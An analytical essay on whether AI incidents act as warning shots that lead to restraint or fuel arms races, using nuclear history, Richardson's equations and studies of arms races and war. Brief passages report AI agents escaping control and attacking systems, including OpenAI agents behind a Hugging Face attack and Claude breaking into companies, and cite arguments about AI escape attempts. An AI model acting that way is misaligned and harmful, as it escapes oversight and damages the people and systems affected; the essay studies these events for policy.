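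A bigger gap is that the paper leaves autonomous rogue AI for future work. The Hugging Face attack fits the paper's criteria fairly well. It was sudden, it surprised most politicians, and OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible. But it had little visceral impact, because no ordinary person lost electricity or money. The backlash was still only partial, since the reaction included both the shutdown bill and Sacks's demand for fewer restrictions.

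### What civil disasters changed

Nuclear accidents and the ozone hole offer some precedents for an agreement between countries. One comparison of these cases is about why some warnings led to treaties and others did not.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 caused about 140,000 people to leave the area. It happened 12 days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident. Birkland found that the nuclear industry presented the accident to Congress as a success because the backup safety systems had worked. Foreign governments studied the American reports and some sent observers, but they did not agree on a treaty. The harm was confined to the United States, and the obvious remedies were domestic. American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect and compare their plants.

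The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. Within five months, governments had agreed two conventions, one requiring states to give early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could draft them quickly because it already had the experts and the Soviet Union was a member. Nuclear operators also formed a worldwide association modelled on the American institute. But neither convention limited any country's nuclear programme. An AI equivalent might be a duty to report escaped agents, which would have been useful in July 2026 but would not slow anyone's AI development.

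The ozone hole led to stronger limits. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, but industry delayed regulation for about a decade. In 1985 researchers reported a hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out 98 per cent of these chemicals relative to 1990 levels. The United Nations had already done preparatory work for an agreement, and DuPont, a major producer, had developed substitutes it could sell at a profit. AI companies are in a harder position because the product they would sell as protection is often the one that causes the danger.

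The comparison's author draws out five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

- A capable institution already exists, and the countries concerned trust it.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political interests point in the same direction.
- A solution is ready.

These conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. The comparison covers only four main cases, and the conditions overlap, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Fukushima in 2011 received the same severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA still existed, yet governments agreed only to a non-binding action plan.

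### Would the same conditions help after a deliberate attack?

The disasters above were accidents or side effects, and most of the five conditions work much less well when a rival causes the harm on purpose.

Clear attribution may make restraint less likely after an attack because governments then know whom to punish, whereas after Chernobyl it helped them see which problem to solve. Uncertainty isn't much better. The dispute over the origin of Covid-19, for example, made cooperation between the United States and China harder. Agreement would be most likely after an attack that investigators could firmly trace to an accident.

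Accidents and attacks also differ in whom they harm. Chernobyl contaminated the Soviet Union first, so the Soviet government shared the problem. A competent attacker tries to avoid hurting itself. A flawed attack might still spread to the attacker's own networks, and in that respect it could encourage cooperation more than a precise attack would.

An attack damages any political alignment that existed before it. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and a deliberate attack would probably go to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto action. The responses already available would mostly be sanctions, retaliation and larger budgets.

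Rivals can still agree to restraint after a deliberate confrontation, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. But they have to fear the weapon itself more than each other, and we can't learn from the civil disasters how often that happens.

### Do warning shots help?

In If Anyone Builds It, a companion to their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubt that warning shots will help much. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. Its first attempts to escape will look feeble, and people will treat later ones as old news. They also argue that any disaster people survive will come from a fairly weak AI, so people may fix that AI's fault and carry on.

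They also doubt that AI companies can learn from accidents as engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions meant to land on the moon did so. AI companies, by contrast, mostly retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Anthropic's simulated break-ins support this view, since the newer models behaved better but still far from safely.

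Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, raises a more basic objection, that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event. Gwern was writing about Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some people saw an early sign of dangerous AI, while others saw a funny bug that Microsoft could patch. Someone who promises to take the risk seriously after a warning shot can therefore still decide that any given event wasn't one.

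Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people need to understand the danger before an attack for it to serve as a warning. Elmore imagines an AI that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. The hospitals report the deaths one by one, blaming power cuts or faulty updates, while their lawyers look for other explanations. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have moved on. ChatGPT worked as a warning shot for Elmore, because years of thinking about language and computers had made its importance obvious. Elmore left another career and started the group within months. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, raises the related worry that political groups now get such different news that they may never agree on what happened.

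Warning shots could also make matters worse. One MIRI researcher guessed that a shock in 2023 at least a tenth as deadly as the 11 September attacks would have had an 85 per cent chance of no major effect, a 12 per cent chance of making things much worse and a 3 per cent chance of making them much better. The researcher called these numbers very unreliable, but gave two reasons why a shock might do harm. The most safety-conscious countries may pass the strictest rules, which would slow careful developers but not reckless ones, and a shock could persuade everybody else that AI is powerful enough to deserve far more investment.

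Others think small incidents can gradually improve governments' and companies' ability to respond. The Three Mile Island accident didn't lead to a treaty, but it did lead the nuclear industry to set up an institute that operators copied after Chernobyl. On this view, each AI incident is a chance to add some capacity, such as reporting rules or teams of investigators, before the next. Some people think restraint doesn't require a disaster at all, because concern has grown quickly since the start of 2026 and politicians can understand a threat to their own lives before it has killed anyone. They point out that governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. Some of those governments, however, responded by building the bomb as fast as they could.

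The political response in 2026 gives some support to the optimists' view that an attack can lead to restraint. Common Dreams reports that ten members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, cited the Hugging Face attack in a letter that called the recent incidents "warning shots". AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a Republican senator opened an investigation and a Democrat demanded that federal cybersecurity agencies get access to information about OpenAI's models. The Hugging Face attack did far less known harm than the Mexican breach, so politicians respond to more than damage. It helped that the culprit and the victim were both companies they could summon.

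Attention is easier to get than legislation, though. AP notes that a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, and that Congress did little to follow up. A politician who turned to this plan after an attack could keep the development spending and drop the safeguards.

The sceptics are right that people can draw different lessons from the same incident. But they would be wrong to conclude that incidents are useless, because a government can learn from them how to report and contain accidents without accepting that superintelligence will kill everyone. It is less clear that such modest steps would restrain a race.

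### One power cut, three culprits

In a hypothetical attack, AI agents shut down electrical substations in January and two million homes lose power. On the third day, the agents repeat a failed command, and engineers recognise the pattern, lock them out and restore power. The table gives a best guess at what would follow, depending on who was responsible.

| | Foreign state | Criminal group | Domestic company's runaway agents |
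|---|---|---|---|
| Main target of anger | The foreign government | The criminals, then the AI supplier | The company |
| Who takes charge | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Police and cybersecurity agencies | Regulators, courts and legislators, with security agencies |
| Easiest remedy | Retaliation and more military AI | Arrests, limits on access and better defences | Lawsuits, shutdown powers and stricter testing |
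| What rivals may conclude | They need to prepare for retaliation | They could be next | The company's country has powerful agents it can't control |
| Likely effect on the race | Faster | Mixed | Slower at home, uncertain abroad |

If a foreign state used AI to cut a country's power, few people there would support restraint. The company whose model the attackers used might even argue that it should build a better one for defence, as Anthropic did after the Chinese espionage campaign. Officials who wanted limits on AI would have to explain why their country should slow down just after an enemy had used AI against it.

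Governments have more room to cooperate when the attacker is a criminal group, because such a group threatens all of them. But if the group operated from a rival's territory, the victim might treat the rival as an accomplice. Restricting access to AI models can also be a form of competition. ECNS reports that the US government was considering new restrictions on Chinese AI models. If criminals used one of these models in an attack, officials could defend a ban on safety grounds while American companies gained customers.

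The case for restraint is strongest when the attack comes from a domestic company's runaway agents, because the government can't blame a foreign enemy and a court can find the company, make it pay damages and demand its records. The attack would still be a security matter. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the think tank RAND ran four times. Participants played the president's top national security officials and had to recommend a US response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. People in those jobs think about rivals even when a rival isn't responsible. A foreign government might doubt that the attack was an accident, or conclude that it needs equally capable agents, and American liability law wouldn't stop it from acquiring them.

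In the first days, officials would not know which of the three had happened. As an illustration, suppose they think that failing to prepare for a real foreign attack would be four times as harmful as arming against an innocent rival, and let *p* be the probability that a foreign state did it. The expected harm is 4*p* from waiting and 1 − *p* from arming, so they arm whenever *p* is above 20 per cent, even if they think a domestic accident three times as likely as a foreign attack. A wise government would also count the rival's reaction as part of the harm from arming, which would raise the threshold. A frightened government might overlook that reaction, and it could commit the money long before investigators found that a local company was to blame.

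## How arms races feed themselves, and whether they end in war

A government that arms against the wrong country can't simply undo the mistake by apologising, because the other country may have started arming in response. Each then has reason to fear the other's weapons, whoever carried out the original attack. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe this process in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. He published a first version in 1919, and his equations remain one of the two main ways of modelling an arms race, alongside game theory.

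### Richardson's equations

The model follows two countries, A and B. A's level of arms is x, B's is y, and t is time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which A's arms are growing. The term ky means that A arms faster the more arms B has, and k measures how strongly A reacts. The term −ax, which Richardson called fatigue, slows A's arming because of the cost of the arms it already has. The last term, g, is grievance, a standing hostility that would make A arm even if B had no weapons. In the second equation, l, b and h are the corresponding coefficients for B.

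Governments have sometimes followed rules like this openly. Before 1914, for example, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined (Ron Smith, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, 2020).

The build-up stops when both speeds are zero, which happens at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). If hostility is positive on both sides, the countries reach this point only if ab is greater than kl. To see why, suppose A adds one unit of arms. B eventually adds l/b units in response, and A answers that with kl/ab units. If kl is smaller than ab, each round is smaller than the last and the build-up dies away, but if kl is larger, the rounds get bigger and the arms grow without limit.

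Suppose the two countries are identical, with fatigue (a) of 1, a reaction rate (k) of 0.5 and hostility (g) of 1. Each country's arms level settles at g/(a − k) = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The units are arbitrary, but the number is useful for comparisons.

| What an attack changes | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Hostility rises to 2 on both sides | 4 | 4 |
| Reaction rate rises to 0.8 on both sides | 5 | 5 |
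| Both of these changes together | 10 | 10 |
| Hostility rises to 2 in A only | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Fatigue rises to 1.5 on both sides | 1 | 1 |
| Reaction rate rises above 1 on both sides | Never | Never |

Usually only one country suffers the attack. If that country is A, and only A becomes more hostile, B still ends up with a third more arms than before. B's build-up also adds to A's, which would have stopped at 3 if B had stayed at 2.

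A change in the reaction rate, k, can do more damage than a change in hostility. An attack would raise k if officials who once ignored a rival's new data centres began to treat each one as a threat. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.8 on both sides multiplies the final level of arms by 2.5 and makes the race last longer. The remaining distance to the final level halves every 1.4 units of time when k is 0.5, and every 3.5 units when k is 0.8.

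Panic in one country isn't enough to cause a runaway race. If B keeps its reaction rate at 0.5, A's can rise to anything below 2 and the build-up will still end. At 1.5, for example, A settles at 10 and B at 6, which is expensive but finite. Adding a third rival makes things worse. If three countries all have the original numbers and each reacts to both of the others, the build-up never ends, even though any two of them alone would settle at 2. This is discouraging for AI, where the competitors include several companies as well as two superpowers.

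### What the model leaves out

Richardson acknowledged the biggest omission, writing that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Nobody in the model bluffs, negotiates, runs out of money or decides to attack. Richardson suggested that runaway growth could lead to war, but Smith notes that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

The variables are also vague. Arms could mean spending, warheads, missile accuracy or hostility itself, so a researcher can keep trying measures until one fits. Richardson took the rapid growth in European military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support for his model. But spending could grow in the same way if each country's arms industry pushed for bigger budgets, or if both countries were reacting to a third. Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan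 seemed to fit one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both went nuclear.

For AI, the model's most serious omission may be increasing returns. Richardson assumed the arms a country already has slow down its next purchases. AI that helps build better AI would do the opposite and weaken the fatigue term. In the example above, if fatigue fell from 1 to 0.6, both sides would settle at 10 instead of 2. If it fell below 0.5, they would never settle, even though neither had become more hostile or quicker to react. Smith cites work by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argue that increasing returns strengthen whoever is already ahead and push the others towards different methods, such as terrorist attacks. They also think a system like this can settle at more than one level, so arms control might move it from a high level to a low one.

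The model therefore can't forecast how much countries will spend after an AI attack, but it is useful for asking whether the attack has made them angrier, jumpier or more tired of the contest, since these have quite different effects.

### The security dilemma

The classic explanation for Richardson's reaction rate is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950. It explains why a country that only wants to be left alone would arm against another that wants the same. No world government protects states from each other, so each has to look after itself, and none can be sure what the others intend. A neighbour's weapons can look exactly the same whether it bought them out of fear or for conquest.

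Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) argues that the security dilemma is much worse in some periods than in others, depending on two conditions, one of which is the offence-defence balance. Trager's *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) sets out the usual reasons for thinking an advantage for attackers is dangerous. States that want more territory are likelier to try to take it, because they expect to succeed. Every state would rather strike first than be struck, so even one with no interest in its neighbour's land may attack out of fear. If defenders have the advantage, a state can let its rival buy a good deal of equipment without matching it, so in Richardson's terms k is low.

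The other condition is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If the difference is clear, a peaceful state can buy only defences, such as fortresses, and a state that buys offensive weapons gives its neighbours some warning. Of the four possible combinations of these conditions, Jervis thought the worst was the one in which attackers have the advantage and the two kinds of weapon look alike, and the safest was the one in which defenders have the advantage and the two kinds can be told apart. In the other two, states either get some warning of aggression or can wait and see without much risk.

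### Both tests applied to AI

Nobody knows yet whether AI favours attack or defence. In computer security, defenders have to close every way in because an attacker needs only one, and hospitals and benefit offices are slow to install fixes. But a software maker can search its own code before an attacker sees it, and one repair then protects every customer. Anthropic was betting on this advantage when it gave defenders early access to Mythos. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 suggest that attackers have an edge mainly against badly run networks, since weak passwords were enough for Claude to get into real companies. That could change quickly. Kempkey and colleagues think the balance between attack and defence partly determines whether military AI competition makes war between great powers more likely.

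Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would be an extreme case. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States must build it first because it would bring a decisive military advantage. They point out that if this is true, China and Russia have strong reason to stop the project before it is finished, perhaps by attacking data centres and chip factories. A decisive advantage would also have to overcome nuclear retaliation, which James Fearon, as mentioned earlier, doubts AI could do. But a rival that merely believed the advantage would be decisive might still attack pre-emptively.

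AI does badly on the second test, because the owner of software that finds security flaws can switch from fixing them to exploiting them in an afternoon. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that countries could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, because inspectors could easily tell such a project from civilian AI and it would not be integrated into the rest of the economy. That looked more plausible in December 2024 than it does now, since Anthropic's restricted hacking system, Mythos, and its public product, Fable, differ mainly in their safeguards. Even an inspector who identified a superintelligence project would still have to guess what its owner meant to do with it.

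In computer security, then, AI is probably closer to Jervis's worst world than to his best one, though mostly because of the second test.

Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody raced and will race only if it expects its rival to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose, using invented values, that a state values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 8, both racing at 4, and holding back while its rival races at 0. It should then hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. An attack that cut its confidence from 75 to 60 per cent would be enough to start a race that neither side wanted. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and mainly want to survive. Some governments fit that assumption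 poorly, but a less rational government could easily lose trust over weaker evidence.

### Spiral or deterrence

Jervis used the term "spiral model" for the process in which two frightened states drive each other to arm, according to Charles Glaser's 1997 article *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. On this view, a state that arms after an attack confirms its rival's fears and ends up less safe. On the deterrence view, the rival is seeking an opportunity, so restraint looks like weakness and invites the next attack. The difficulty is that both views can be right about different rivals.

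People who believe arms races lead to war usually have 1914 in mind. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War began, later wrote that great armaments lead inevitably to war. People who believe arming prevents war usually think of Hitler. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts that he hoped Britain and France would stand still while Germany rearmed. Both countries began to rearm in 1935 and 1936, intending to do just enough to deter him and make him negotiate. The essay calls both lessons too crude, because political conflicts cause both wars and arms races, and the long arms race of the Cold War did not end in war between the superpowers.

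The right policy depends on what the rival wants. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, explains that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state by strengthening one's own forces and showing resolve. If the rival is merely insecure, the same measures may make it more dangerous.

An early, flawed AI attack is poor evidence of what kind of rival a state faces, since an accident can look deliberate. A greedy state could also blame a deliberate attack on runaway agents, and after the summer of 2026 that excuse would sound quite believable. A government that holds the spiral view might accept the excuse too readily, and one that holds the deterrence view might reject it even when it was true.

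### Counting arms races and wars

Political scientists have tried to settle the argument by counting cases. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending to work out how fast it was rising before the dispute. He then multiplied the two countries' rates, so that the result should be high only if both were arming quickly at the same time.

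| | Arms race before the dispute | No arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute became a war | 23 | 3 |
| Dispute did not become a war | 5 | 68 |

In Wallace's data, 82 per cent of the disputes that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Such a strong result made other researchers suspicious. They could not reproduce his index, and because it multiplied the two countries' rates of arming, it could give a high score when only one was arming very fast. Wallace also split the two world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate case. The pairs were hardly independent, since most of these countries went to war because others already had. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan, which went to war in 1945, years after the Second World War began.

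Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, repeated the exercise with different coding and a different index, covering serious disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970. Of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up, 3 (25 per cent) became wars, compared with 10 of the 74 others (about 14 per cent). Almost 77 per cent of the wars therefore had no arms race before them. One version of this table in circulation gives 3 out of 13 and 9 out of 73, which doesn't match Diehl's percentages. Diehl concluded that there was no apparent relationship between mutual build-ups and escalation to war, but with only three wars in the arms race group, he could easily have missed a moderate one.

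Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes, and every combination showed a positive link between arms races and escalation to war. In one test, which used Diehl's measure and 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26 per cent), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8 per cent). If there were no real link, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 10,000. Excluding the disputed pairs from the world wars changed little. Sample also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that were at war with each other within five years.

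Sample's figures are the most believable of the three. In them, the risk of war is roughly three times as high after an arms race, but about three-quarters of these disputes still ended without war.

Sample's later paper, *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), extended the study to smaller countries. It found that mutual build-ups raised the risk of war in disputes between two major states and between two minor ones, but not between a major state and a minor one. After the Second World War, the pattern among major states disappeared. Nuclear weapons are an obvious possible reason, though not the only one. The postwar record of major states is the most relevant to the United States and China, and also the most reassuring. If Katzke and Futerman are right that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence, that reassurance may not last.

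### The disputes that never happened

All these studies begin with disputes, so they miss the cases where deterrence worked because an arms race frightened both sides out of quarrelling. For example, 100 pairs of rivals that race might have 20 disputes, 5 of which become wars, while 100 pairs that don't race might have 60 disputes, 6 of which become wars. Anyone who studied only disputes would report that racing raised the risk of war from 10 to 25 per cent, although the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

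Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying arms races separately from disputes, among pairs of strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993. They could then check whether racing pairs had fewer disputes in the first place. Arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, and this held in a statistical model that treated getting into a dispute and going to war as separate steps. The finding is the best evidence against the deterrence view, at least as a general rule about rivals who arm against each other.

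A more recent study, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), suggests the opposite. It compared military spending with armed conflict in 161 countries over 75 years and found no rise in conflict in the first two or three years after spending went up. A 12 per cent increase in spending was associated with a 2 per cent lower chance of conflict ten years later. This is a small difference, about half a percentage point, because conflict occurs in 26 per cent of the country-years studied.

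Most of that fall was in civil wars, and the country-level data showed no clear effect on wars between states. When Benmelech and Monteiro looked at pairs of countries, more spending went with less conflict only if they included indirect conflict, such as backing the other country's enemies, and they had just 61 conflicts to study. The results also differed by type of government, with the same increase in spending linked to a 3.6 per cent lower risk in democracies and a 0.84 per cent higher risk in autocracies.

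Benmelech and Monteiro's study doesn't really contradict Gibler and colleagues, because a country can raise its military spending without being in a race with anyone. But it counts against the idea that every increase in spending is dangerous. They also found that higher spending went with more battle deaths in the wars that did occur.

### Arming because war is coming

These numbers don't prove that arms races cause wars. A government that learns of a coming invasion will arm, and when the invasion comes, the data will show an arms race followed by a war. Two countries may also arm and fight for the same reason, such as land they both claim. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* finds that arms races are most likely where the stakes are high, and high stakes make wars more likely too.

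Researchers can correct for some of this. Sample (1998), in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, accounted for what each dispute was about, the countries' past disputes, the balance of power and the burden of military spending, and the link remained strong. But the most important factor to hold constant is how likely leaders privately thought war was, and nobody has a record of that. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample's first article that researchers still had to find out whether the relationship was direct, indirect or spurious. The same uncertainty affects the more comforting results. Benmelech and Monteiro argue that countries arm when they expect conflict, so their estimates should make spending look more dangerous than it is. But a growing economy could both pay for a bigger army and make conflict less likely, which would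 make spending look less dangerous than it is.

Wallace's more modest claim, that an arms race is at least an early warning that a dispute may turn into a war, holds up against most of the criticism of his numbers. Such a warning is useful even if arms races don't cause wars. But an AI arms race could easily give no such warning, because the studies measure military build-ups and companies pay for most AI development.

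### When racing is a sound response

Glaser (2004) argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that the debate should focus on whether a build-up is the best way for a particular state to protect itself in its situation. If it is, the state should arm, even if this leads to war, because its other options were worse. If the build-up fits the situation badly, it makes the state less safe and war more likely than necessary. Glaser calls such races suboptimal and considers them the dangerous ones. By this argument, Britain and France were right to rearm in the 1930s, and the war that followed does not show that rearming was a mistake.

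This test is better than any average across two centuries, but harder to use because a government has to judge its rival's aims, the offence-defence balance and the alternatives. It would know little about any of them just after an AI attack.

Still, the test separates some responses quite well. In the earlier example of a power cut, spare transformers and manual controls would be useful whoever caused it, and they threaten nobody. A stronger AI for attacking other countries' grids makes sense only if a foreign state caused the power cut and threats can deter that state. If either assumption is wrong, the government has started one of Glaser's suboptimal races and its own grid is no safer.

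## Nuclear weapons: how shocks changed the race

Governments have repeatedly had to make the judgement Glaser describes about nuclear weapons, and historians can now compare what leaders believed with what was true. Five shocks stand out: the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, the first Soviet test in 1949, Sputnik in 1957, the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and a run of alarms in 1983. The first three led mainly to more arming. The missile crisis and the 1983 alarms came before important agreements, but the Soviet arsenal kept growing after both.

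| Year | Event | US warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Hiroshima | 2 | 0 |
| 1949 | First Soviet test | 170 | 1 |
| 1957 | Sputnik | 5,543 | 660 |
| 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | 25,540 | 3,322 |
| 1967 | US peak | 31,255 | 8,339 |
| 1983 | Alarms | 23,305 | 35,804 |
| 1986 | Soviet peak | 23,317 | 40,159 |
| 2013 | Thirty years after the alarms | 4,804 | 4,480 |

The US figures are official and come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* for the years up to 1961 and its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) for later years. The Soviet figures are estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, mostly from a table in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. That table gives 45,000 for 1986, but HumanProgress uses a lower figure that fits the preceding years better. The Russian figure for 2013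 is from Kristensen and Norris's *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013).

### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

Stalin knew about the American bomb before Hiroshima because Soviet spies had reported on it for years, and a small Soviet team had been working on one since 1943. But he made the bomb his priority only after Hiroshima was destroyed. Two weeks later he put Lavrenty Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of a crash programme. He expected the United States to use its monopoly to coerce him.

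In June 1946 the United States proposed a way to avoid a race. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the UN, suggested an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mining. The authority would send inspectors, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, with each stage following only after the matching controls were in place. The Soviet government wanted to ban the bomb first. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, the Soviets argued that negotiations could not be fair while the Americans could use their monopoly to force other countries to accept the plan.

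Both positions made sense. If the United States disarmed first, it would have no bomb to counter one the Soviets had built in secret. If the controls came first, foreigners would be inspecting Soviet factories while only the United States had bombs. According to OSTI, the US energy department's information office, American officials never considered concessions on the main proposal, partly because they relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further.

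A more generous offer would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that Stalin followed the talks closely, but he had already begun a crash programme to build the bomb and wanted to deny the United States any political gain. Still, abolition would never again have meant giving up so few weapons, since the United States had only nine warheads in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied this period in *International Control of Powerful Technology* for lessons about governing other dangerous technologies. They found that radical plans for control can attract wide support, but that the support can be fragile and cynical.

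### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, using an American design that its spies had obtained. In 1945 many Western soldiers and politicians had thought the country was so backward that it would need many years to do this, according to The New York Review of Books. Even in the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date was 1953.

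The United States was still far ahead, with 170 warheads to the Soviet Union's one. But the Soviets had just surprised American officials, who feared that the next surprise would be a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". According to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American bombs, told Truman that such a weapon could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

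The commission's scientific advisers met at the end of October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory that designed the first bombs. All eight members present opposed a crash effort to build the Super. In *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949), the majority argued that the weapon's "extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any military advantage, because only the difficulty of delivering it limited its explosive power. The advisers accepted that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but argued that an American Super would not deter it from trying and that ordinary atomic bombs would be enough for the United States to retaliate.

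Two of the advisers, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, went further and suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test from a distance. It would have been much easier to check than the agreement Baruch proposed.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff and several influential scientists and politicians thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the Super. On 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build it. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead.

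The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. Between 1953 and 1955 its stockpile roughly doubled, from 1,169 to 2,422 warheads, but their combined explosive power rose about fortyfold, from 73 to 2,880 megatons. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

Truman was right that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin's government would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness and kept working on the bomb. But the advisers had not relied on Soviet goodwill. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a former head of an American weapons laboratory, argued that waiting would have done the United States little harm. It could have restarted work after the Soviet test of 1953, and its atomic bombs would have protected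 it in the meantime. York had the advantage of hindsight. Even without it, Truman could have offered the pledge and continued the research while he waited for an answer, but the fear of being second made that look dangerous too.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, Americans learned that it had a rocket powerful enough to reach them. The satellite was harmless, but a similar rocket could carry a hydrogen bomb across the world in about half an hour, and nobody could shoot it down.

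In 1958 American intelligence, which had underestimated Soviet scientists in 1949, overestimated how fast Soviet factories could build missiles. It estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the supposed "missile gap". President Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights, which he could not publish. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the real number seems to have been four.

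The American missile programme did not shrink after Kennedy's officials learned there was no missile gap. By then, Congress, the Air Force and the contractors all expected the missiles. According to Brookings' *50 Facts About U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, the United States built more than 1,000 launch pads and silos for intercontinental missiles between 1957 and 1964, at a cost of nearly $14 billion in 1996 dollars.

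Sputnik had less effect on the number of warheads than the table suggests. The US stockpile grew by about 48 per cent a year in the four years before Sputnik and about 42 per cent a year in the four years after. The United States decided in the early 1950s, after the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War, to build most of the factories that made this growth possible. Sputnik mainly changed how the United States planned to deliver its warheads.

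It also made commanders fear that missiles would destroy their bombers on the ground, so the Air Force began keeping some bombers in the air with live weapons on board. On 24 January 1961, one of these bombers leaked fuel and broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its crew. Two hydrogen bombs fell out, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One came down by parachute and went through most of its arming steps. A government engineer who reviewed the accident years later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. The bomber was on alert against a surprise attack that the Soviet Union, with its handful of missiles, could not have carried out successfully.

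### The Cuban missile crisis

The response to Sputnik also helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. The United States placed medium-range missiles in Turkey and Italy, partly to make up for the long-range missiles it did not yet have. In October 1961 it announced that it was well ahead, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. Khrushchev wanted to protect his ally Cuba, and medium-range missiles there would also be a cheap way to make up for the long-range ones he lacked.

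An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and some of his advisers urged him to bomb the sites and invade. They did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion. After 13 days of secret deliberation and public confrontation, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take the American missiles out of Turkey.

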